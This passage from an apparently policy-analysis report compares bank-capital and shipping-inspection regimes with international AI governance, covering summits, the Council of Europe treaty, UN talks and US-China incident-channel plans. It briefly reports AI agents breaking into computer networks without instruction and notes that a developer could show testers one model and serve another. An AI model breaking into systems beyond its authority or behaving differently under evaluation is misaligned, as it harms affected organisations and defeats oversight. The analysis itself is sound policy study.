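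Studies comparing banks suggest that the rule helped raise capital. Jackson and colleagues concluded that firmly applied standards make weak banks rebuild their capital faster. Van Roy (2008), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour in the Early 1990*, compared six countries and found this pattern only in the United States, where weak banks raised their ratios faster than strong ones. The effect may therefore have depended more on national enforcement than on the shared minimum ratio. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the Accord had made competition more equal.

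Banks also learned to meet the rule without becoming safer. A loan to a very secure company and one to a heavily indebted start-up both required 8% capital, so a bank could switch to risky borrowers, who pay more interest, without needing more capital. Shortening a loan to a bank in certain poorer countries from 13 months to 11 cut the loan's risk weight from 100% to 20%.

Banks' most important method of lowering their required capital was securitization. A bank sold a bundle of loans to a separate company, which paid for them by issuing bonds to investors. If the bank promised to cover the first losses, it kept most of the risk, but its required capital could fall by more than half. The bank could lower the requirement further by having the separate company make the loans itself, and some promises to investors required no capital at all. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups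 had more than $200 billion of such bonds outstanding, not counting those backed by mortgages. This averaged more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks also securitize loans for other reasons, but Jackson and colleagues thought avoiding the capital rule was a strong motive here.

The concession on share gains turned out badly in Japan. Share prices halved after 1989, and the gains that had counted as capital shrank with them. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that the capital ratios of Japan's large city banks would average 8.4% if the Nikkei share index stood at 24,500, but only 7.4% at 18,500. Officials refused to ask for a lower minimum, but they enforced the existing one less strictly. Tamura describes how they went easy on banks that hid bad loans, and in 1998 politicians pushed through more lenient accounting rules.

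### Waiting for one another over Basel III

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed that the old ratios had given little protection. The Basel Committee responded with Basel III, which requires more capital of better quality. Countries adopted most of it during the 2010s. The last parts, agreed by 2019, limit how far banks may use their own models to reduce their requirements. They also raise the capital banks need for trading in shares, bonds and other assets. Countries were supposed to apply these parts from 2022, but the deadline was moved to 2023 because of the pandemic.

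The United States proposed its version in 2023. It would have raised capital requirements considerably, by more than the Basel Committee had asked, but it failed. Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and members of the Federal Reserve's own board. In March 2026 American regulators replaced it with a proposal that would reduce the capital required of the largest banks by up to an estimated 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). The new proposal set no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). On December 1 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

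Other countries had been waiting for the American rules. In January 2025 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, citing the competitiveness of British banks and uncertainty about when the American rules would take effect. It later put off part of the trading rules until 2028.

*EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the European Union has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025 but had already postponed the trading rules for two years, the longest delay its law allowed. In June 2026 the European Commission used a different method to delay their effect. From 2027 to the end of 2029, banks that would need more capital under the new rules may multiply their calculated requirement by a factor that offsets the increase. The EU's parliament and governments had up to six months to object.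 The responsible commissioner said, "Europe's banks must be able to compete on equal terms with their international peers," as quoted in Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*.

The Commission also wants to use the time to see what the United States and Britain do before it chooses a long-term approach. It may not return to the original rules. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Commission intends to start work on permanent changes so that European banks can compete equally with American ones. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the United States has also rejected the output floor, which limits how much banks' own models can lower their capital requirements, and that this leaves the EU with another hard decision.

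This is among the clearest documented cases of leveling-down, because officials say openly that they are holding back a safety standard out of concern about competitors. It happened even though the governments had already agreed on the standard and their regulators meet regularly and publish what they do. Their agreement has no penalty for adopting the standard late. The damage is limited because the delays affect the last additions to Basel III, and banks in all three places still have to hold much more capital than before the crisis.

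### How shipowners choose a flag

Every merchant ship has the nationality of the country where its owner registers it. Under international law this country, called the flag state, must make sure that the ship is seaworthy and its crew competent. But owners can choose almost any country. A flag of convenience is the flag of a country that registers ships for foreign owners, usually for a fee and with low taxes and few limits on whom the owners may hire. In the 1920s American owners moved passenger ships to the Panamanian flag to serve alcohol during Prohibition. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage.

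Safety is only one of the costs that owners save on by registering ships abroad, and probably not the largest. The US Maritime Administration estimated in 2011 that an American-flagged ship cost about 2.7 times as much to run as a foreign-flagged one, mainly because of crew wages. But a country that earns fees from shipowners has the same reason to be lenient with them as Delaware has with company managers, since an owner who dislikes an inspection can move to another registry within days.

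Shipping already had common minimum standards. Treaties drawn up through the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, set rules for hulls, lifeboats, fire equipment and pollution, and the main flag-of-convenience states had joined many of them. As with the Basel Accord, each country was responsible for enforcing the rules, in this case on the ships it registered. Some flag states enforced them poorly, and other countries' coasts were damaged as a result. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tons of oil.

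### How the ports answered

A country can inspect foreign ships in its ports because they are on its territory. Fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate these inspections in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, signed in January 1982. Each promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports. Nearly all of coastal Europe now takes part, as does Canada. Inspectors enforce existing treaties, and the memorandum created no new technical standards.

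An inspector first boards the ship to check its certificates and general condition. If the inspector has clear grounds to suspect a problem, a closer inspection follows, which can include drills and a look at the engine room. For minor faults, the inspector sets a deadline for repair. If a fault makes the ship clearly dangerous to its crew or the sea, the port detains it until the owner fixes the fault, and the owner pays the costs. A large ship can earn tens of thousands of dollars a day, so even a short detention is expensive.

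Since 2011 the members have chosen which ships to inspect by risk instead of by quota. A high-risk ship faces an inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship may go two or three years without one. A ship's age, type, record, operating company and flag all affect its rating.

The members also publish a yearly ranking of flags, divided into white, grey and black lists. They compare each flag's detention rate over three years with an expected rate of 7%, leaving a margin for chance. A flag with 100 inspections goes on the black list if 12 or more ended in detention, and on the white list if no more than two did. A ship under a black-listed flag loses access to the region's ports for at least three months after its third detention within three years.

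The ranking partly reversed the direction of competition among registries. Samuel Barrows, in a 2009 essay on the change, called it a race to the top "at last". An owner whose ships trade with Europe now saves time and money by choosing a flag with a good record, so a registry can attract business by removing bad ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, both still flags of convenience, have long been on the white list.

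A country could once have avoided the treaties by not signing them. The memorandum prevents this with a clause that ships of non-signatories receive "no more favourable treatment". If a flag state never joined a convention on crew training, for example, inspectors still apply the convention's requirements to its ships. This is a market-access condition, a rule that outsiders must meet a standard before they may sell, dock or operate in the members' territory. It doesn't require the flag state's consent, because that state's ships can stay away.

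### Detentions, losses and the effect of inspections

Members of the Paris Memorandum detained about 9.5% of the ships they inspected in 2000, a little over 3% in 2010 and about 4% in recent years. The figures before and after 2011 aren't strictly comparable, because inspectors now concentrate on riskier ships. Ship losses have fallen far more, from over 200 large ships a year worldwide in the early 1990s to 27 in 2024, according to the insurer Allianz. Better navigation, newer ships and double hulls on tankers also contributed, so the fall can't all be due to inspections.

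Studies of individual ships separate the causes better. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) followed ships that Sweden inspected between 1996 and 2001 and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63%. But owners might repair mainly what inspectors look at. Sabine Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij (2011) instead studied total losses, using data on more than half a million ship arrivals from 2002 to 2007. They estimated that an inspection by the American or Australian authorities prevented losses worth $70,000 to $190,000 on average, depending on the type of ship. The median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so much of the benefit came from relatively few dangerous ships.

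Inspectors also miss defects. The tanker *Erika* had passed through several port inspections before it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, with corrosion deep in its structure. An owner can also move a bad ship to routes where inspections are weaker. Partly for this reason, most other regions have set up agreements modeled on the Paris one, but their members don't all inspect with the same care.

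Ships that never call at a member's port escape the agreement altogether. Since 2022 Russia has exported much of its oil in old tankers that have doubtful insurance and often change flags, some of which are fraudulent. These tankers pass close to European coasts on their way to Asia, but international law gives coastal states only limited powers to stop a passing ship.

### What each kind of agreement needs

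A common minimum standard on the Basel model needs regulators who will enforce it even when this hurts their own country's companies, which Japan's regulators did not do in the 1990s. The standard also needs a measure that reflects the actual danger, because companies will learn to satisfy the measure without becoming safer, as banks did with risk weights. A rule for AI based on the computing power used in training would encourage companies to do the same. Each party also has to believe that the others will implement the standard on time, or it will wait for them, as the EU is now doing.

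A market-access condition can work without the cooperation of the outsider's government. It requires a market that outsiders need and a place where officials can stop them. The members must also trust one another, because a port that inspected carelessly could take traffic from its neighbors. The Paris Memorandum is therefore also a common minimum standard among Europe's ports. Pressure over market access also contributed to the Basel Accord, which Japan's banks accepted partly because they feared for their place in New York and London. Proposals to certify countries for AI would similarly combine a common minimum standard with a market-access condition.

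Governments can keep some foreign AI services out of their markets. On March 31, 2023, OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing their data. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check, much as a detained ship may sail once its defects are fixed. In January 2025 the same authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop serving Italians, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Users could still reach blocked services with software that disguises their location, but a company that wants paying business customers can't rely on people who evade a block.

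The method fails for models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. Like the Brussels effect, it also misses models used only in-house, and it can't stop AI agents that attack computers over the internet without needing access to any market. These cases are like the tankers that sail past, and they include some of the most dangerous.

AI models are also harder to inspect than ships. An inspector boards the same ship that will sail, but a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and serve customers another. Tests of the finished model also reveal little about how securely the developer keeps its weights or what it does with more capable models before release. To check these, an importing country would have to demand access to the foreign laboratory as a condition of sale. American drug regulators already do something similar, inspecting foreign factories and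 refusing drugs from those that turn them away.

Whether a developer would agree depends on how much the market is worth to it. The EU could probably get American AI companies to agree to a lot, because they earn money there. The United States and China have much less leverage of this kind over each other, because the leading American chatbots are not officially available in China, and Americans can run many Chinese models without buying anything from their developers.

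## AI summits and the United Nations: what states have agreed

Officials enforce the bank and shipping rules, but states have nothing comparable in force for frontier AI. They have issued declarations at a series of summits, drawn up one treaty that has yet to take effect, and started a yearly discussion at the United Nations (UN).

| Text or forum | Who has joined | Duties | Checks | Penalties |
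|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 countries and the EU | None; an intention to cooperate on frontier risks | None | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None; shared priorities, mostly about access and the public interest | None | None |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None; support for voluntary projects | None | None |
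| Council of Europe convention, open since September 2024 | 20 countries and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI; "address" the risks from private companies | National oversight bodies and a conference of the parties, once in force | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members; 163 countries sent delegations | None | None; a scientific panel reports on AI but not on compliance | None |

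### The summit declarations

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is the most direct of the three about danger. Its signatories, including the United States and China, saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But they did not commit anyone to a level of safety. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each country makes its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances". Companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit six months later.

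The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, shifted the emphasis to digital divides, jobs, energy and market concentration. On frontier risks, it did little more than praise the earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. China and India signed, but ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused. They gave very different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough.

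A year later in Delhi, the United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the same declaration, which required very little of them. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the words "risk" and "safety" don't appear. The passage on security recognizes "industry-led voluntary measures". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

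The number of countries endorsing the summit declaration roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while the warnings about danger disappeared. The larger number of signatories may have weakened the text, but so may each host's choice of themes and the change of US president. The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the Delhi declaration, which suggests that a declaration can gain a reluctant power's support if it leaves out regulation.

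### A binding treaty with few binding effects

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it, but China has not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed in late October 2026 that only the EU had ratified it. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council member.

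Even in force, the Council of Europe treaty would do little to stop competition from lowering safety standards among frontier developers. Under Article 3, governments must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments must only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and each government declares how it will do this. Norway will apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to private companies in full. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

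The treaty also exempts national defense, national security, and research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (European Commission, 2025). A frontier model could therefore fall outside the treaty for months while its developer trains and tests it. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private companies to limit the treaty's effect.

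Each party must set up independent domestic oversight, and a conference of the parties would interpret the treaty and follow how governments carry it out. Portfolio points out that the conference is not a court and can't impose penalties. Signing has some legal effect, since a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object and purpose before ratification. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights in AI before they have to change much at home.

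### What governments wanted from the UN dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. Governments meet for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The mandate gives the meeting no power to set rules or check whether countries follow them.

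More than 1,500 written submissions were received in consultations over the six months before the first session, in Geneva. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop, use and govern AI themselves. Most other groups ranked safety first.

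Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, and many lack the computers and trained staff to benefit from AI. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organization of developing countries, asked for commitments "backed by financing". A framework that only restrained frontier developers would protect these countries from accidents but give them no share in the benefits. A broad agreement on AI may therefore need a bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

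The EU's delegate in Geneva warned against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. Civil society groups wanted red lines, including a ban on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The co-chairs instead reported convergence on four general points, which a government could accept without changing how it treats any frontier model. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI has both promise and wide-ranging effects, countries have unequal access to it, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone.

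The dialogue also receives reports from the Independent International Scientific Panel, a 40-member body co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. It warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the panel's evidence. This probably makes the findings easier for rival governments to accept, but it also makes it easier for them to do so without acting. The panel has a three-year mandate, while the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

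### China's organization and the American refusal

China wants to build its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club.

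Tanner and colleagues summarize a private discussion among policy experts, who noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. The experts saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. They also thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Those models already benefit poorer countries, which may make WAICO more attractive than its vague commitments suggest.

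Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation in Delhi, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, arguing that bureaucracy and centralized control would hold the technology back. The US government prefers voluntary groups that it leads. One of these, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

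Pax Silica and WAICO attract members mainly by offering technology or a place in the technology supply chain. If the sponsor of either group also demanded costly safety measures, it might lose members to the other, much as a strict ship registry can lose shipowners to a lenient one.

### How the consensus rule shaped the autonomous-weapons talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval once a person has activated it. Some of these weapons use AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

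Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the members met in November 2026, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). They had left open whether the rules would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the 128 member states wanted binding law, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Russia's objections over procedure also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week.

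Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. The conference president said members settled on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Early on November 21, the members gave the experts two more years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate is progress after 12 years of talks, but any opponent of binding rules can block them again in 2028.

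The General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, acted much more easily. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that a resolution on these weapons passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3. Russia voted against the resolution and is not bound by it. Supporters of a ban could also write their own treaty, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined either one. A similar treaty on frontier AI that the United States and China did not join would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

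### What consensus can still do

Governments that won't accept binding rules may still agree on definitions. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It also finds a threshold of about 10²⁶ computing operations in South Korean and Chinese documents, and a comparable one in an American draft bill. This agreement is loose, since the Chinese document is not a law, the American bill has not passed, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

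A common definition of a serious incident might be more useful. GCSP suggests a definition that covers stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and significant loss of control, and suggests that companies report incidents within about 72 hours. If California counts a break-in by an AI agent as an incident and another government doesn't, nobody can compare their incident counts to tell which has the safer developers. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions.

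Governments can also share evidence. For the Bletchley summit, Britain announced a report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, according to UK Parliament records. It became the International AI Safety Report, which published its first full edition in January 2025. The report is separate from the UN panel's work. Shared evidence can build the confidence that an assurance game requires, but it doesn't remove the incentive to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

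Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and an international network of such institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States and the EU. Its members have run joint tests to compare their methods, because small differences in how a tester sets up or scores a test can change the result. If they agree on methods, one country can rely on another's results, and a developer may not have to repeat every test abroad. But the institutes can't force a developer to submit a model, and China does not belong to the network. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched its own initiative for pooling evaluation work.

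Finally, lawmakers can draw on non-binding texts when they write binding law. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said that California's incident-reporting rules drew partly on the International AI Safety Report. They also said that the risk categories in the international reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. This influence on national law may be the most valuable result of international consensus so far, because governments can enforce their own laws.

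### Whether a common minimum would be too low

Critics object that agreements among many countries settle on the lowest standard all of them will accept. The Council of Europe treaty provides some evidence for this. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova reviewed the available negotiation documents and concluded that governments had weakened the treaty's protections. French officials had made the same complaint about the nuclear export guidelines.

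Supporters of such agreements reply that a minimum standard doesn't prevent anyone from doing more. The Council of Europe treaty expressly lets its parties give wider protection, and the EU can keep its stricter AI Act. They are right about the law, but that doesn't settle whether the agreement reduces competitive pressure.

Suppose three countries require developers to test a new model for two, six and nine weeks before release. A common minimum of two weeks would change nothing, and developers in the strictest country would still have to test for seven weeks longer than those in the laxest. A minimum of five weeks would add three weeks of testing in the laxest country and reduce the gap to four weeks, while the strictest country kept its nine. An agreement therefore helps stop competition from lowering standards only if its minimum is higher than what the least careful country already requires,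 and that country has the most reason to refuse.

A low minimum standard could do harm if governments treated it as sufficient. American technology companies could then argue that the international standard should override stricter laws, as they already argue a federal standard should. But parties can raise a minimum later, though the nuclear suppliers took 14 years to do so.

A smaller group of states may be able to start with a higher minimum safety standard. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A minimum that only those two countries accepted would cover most frontier development, but either could veto it.

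## The United States and China: what they have agreed and what stands in the way

The United States and China, which could together cover most frontier AI development, have also discussed AI directly, outside the summits and the UN. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, and to keep people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons and major military operations. None of these commitments requires developers in either country to make their models safer.

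### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames a mismatch between the delegations. It says Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more critical of the American side, and says the whole channel was run by generalists who had neither technical knowledge of frontier models nor authority over them.

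According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the AI talks as one way to steady its whole relationship with the United States, much like their earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's, and that their officials had negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This was easy to agree on because each government presumably wanted to keep that decision in human hands whatever its rival did.

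The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without an official dialogue.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to it. President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

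Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal did not include export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing accepted within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

The United States and China describe their AI agreement in nearly the same words in their separate accounts of the visit, an American fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The countries would set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super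 intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The Chinese text also said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither account mentions a safety level, a limit or an inspection.

Bessent described a slightly fuller agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA (2026), the American government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement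 released after the talks contains this agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes a vaguer line from the Chinese readouts, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. In Shenzhen he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he means a deal between two governments with no new international body. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

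The military understanding goes further than the one in Lima because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also harder to keep. Bessent did not say which operations count as major, or whether a person must make the decision or only approve what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. American commanders would face the same temptation. Human control takes time, so like other safety measures it puts whoever keeps it at a disadvantage, and a rival can't see from outside whether the other side is keeping it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and wants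 the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

### How an incident channel would work

The channel was not working in mid-November. VOA cites Reuters, whose sources said the two governments were still relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network without being told to, American officials would see an attack coming from China. Researchers at the Center for International Security and Strategy warn that governments could easily mistake such an incident for intentional escalation. Beijing could quickly explain what the agent was doing, how to recognize it and when the company expected to shut it down.

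Beijing would have to know about an incident before it could send that message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule. California has one, but companies report to the state, normally within 15 days. Chinese rules on generative AI exempt in-house research. Without a duty to report, companies may stay silent. Google, for example, said nothing about Gemini's three break-ins until a newspaper asked.

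The governments would also have to agree on a threshold for giving notice. Triolo suggests that an agent's unauthorized access to computers in the other country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the break-ins of summer 2026 had crossed from one country to the other, all of them would have met Triolo's threshold, but perhaps none would have met Chan's, because they did so little damage. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but requires both sides to admit many embarrassing failures. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

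Triolo would assign dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes, to read and understand the messages. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Secrecy may be the most difficult part. A notice must describe an attack to help the other side stop it, but anyone who reads a description of an unpatched software flaw also learns how to exploit it. The notice may also reveal how capable the model is. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well both sides protect sensitive information. The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the notice, since a state could launch a deliberate attack and report it as an accident.

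### The hotline of 1963

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up because diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They signed the agreement in Geneva on June 20, 1963, and the line opened ten weeks later, on August 30. The AI channel had been promised only about eight weeks before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, so its slow start doesn't yet mean much.

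The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were on a rescue mission. An AI incident channel would likewise help keep each side from misreading what the other is doing. But the hotline carried messages between leaders who already knew what they wanted to say. A closer precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Those governments owned the weapons, whereas private companies run most frontier AI, so officials may not learn of an AI accident until after the people it harmed.

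A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to cut military contacts to show displeasure, and a warning about AI would be most needed at such times. The planned military memorandum may help if it commits both sides to respond during a crisis.

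The incident channel does not set a safety standard. A government could let its developers skip tests and cut safety without breaking any promise made under the channel, as long as it sent every notice on time. Similarly, the hotline between Washington and Moscow did not stop the Soviet arsenal from growing from several thousand warheads when the line opened to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The channel might help indirectly if it led Washington and Beijing to require incident reports at home, since regulators would then learn which developers keep having accidents.

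### A lead to keep and a lead to close

Bessent says American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thought the relationship might not produce much more than September's modest results.

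These beliefs make it hard to win support for a common limit in either capital. Officials who think their country is ahead fear that any pause will let the other catch up, while those who think theirs is gaining see a pause as a way to stop it. China's suspicion is understandable, because some Americans openly combine the aim of making AI safer with that of slowing China's AI development. McGuire has called for safety agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", but only modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington used the talks to press China to stop publishing its models' weights, Beijing would see this as a hidden attempt to hold back its AI industry. In September Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times'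 *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*.

The United States and China could reach an agreement without trusting each other. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, since the governments do not trust each other on these issues. Both would suffer if a criminal group used AI to make a biological weapon. Their shared interest weakens when a safety measure would burden one country more than the other.

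### Chip controls

American companies design the best chips for training frontier models. To keep these chips from China, the United States uses export controls, which require companies to get a license before selling certain goods abroad. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers may get with a license is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips.

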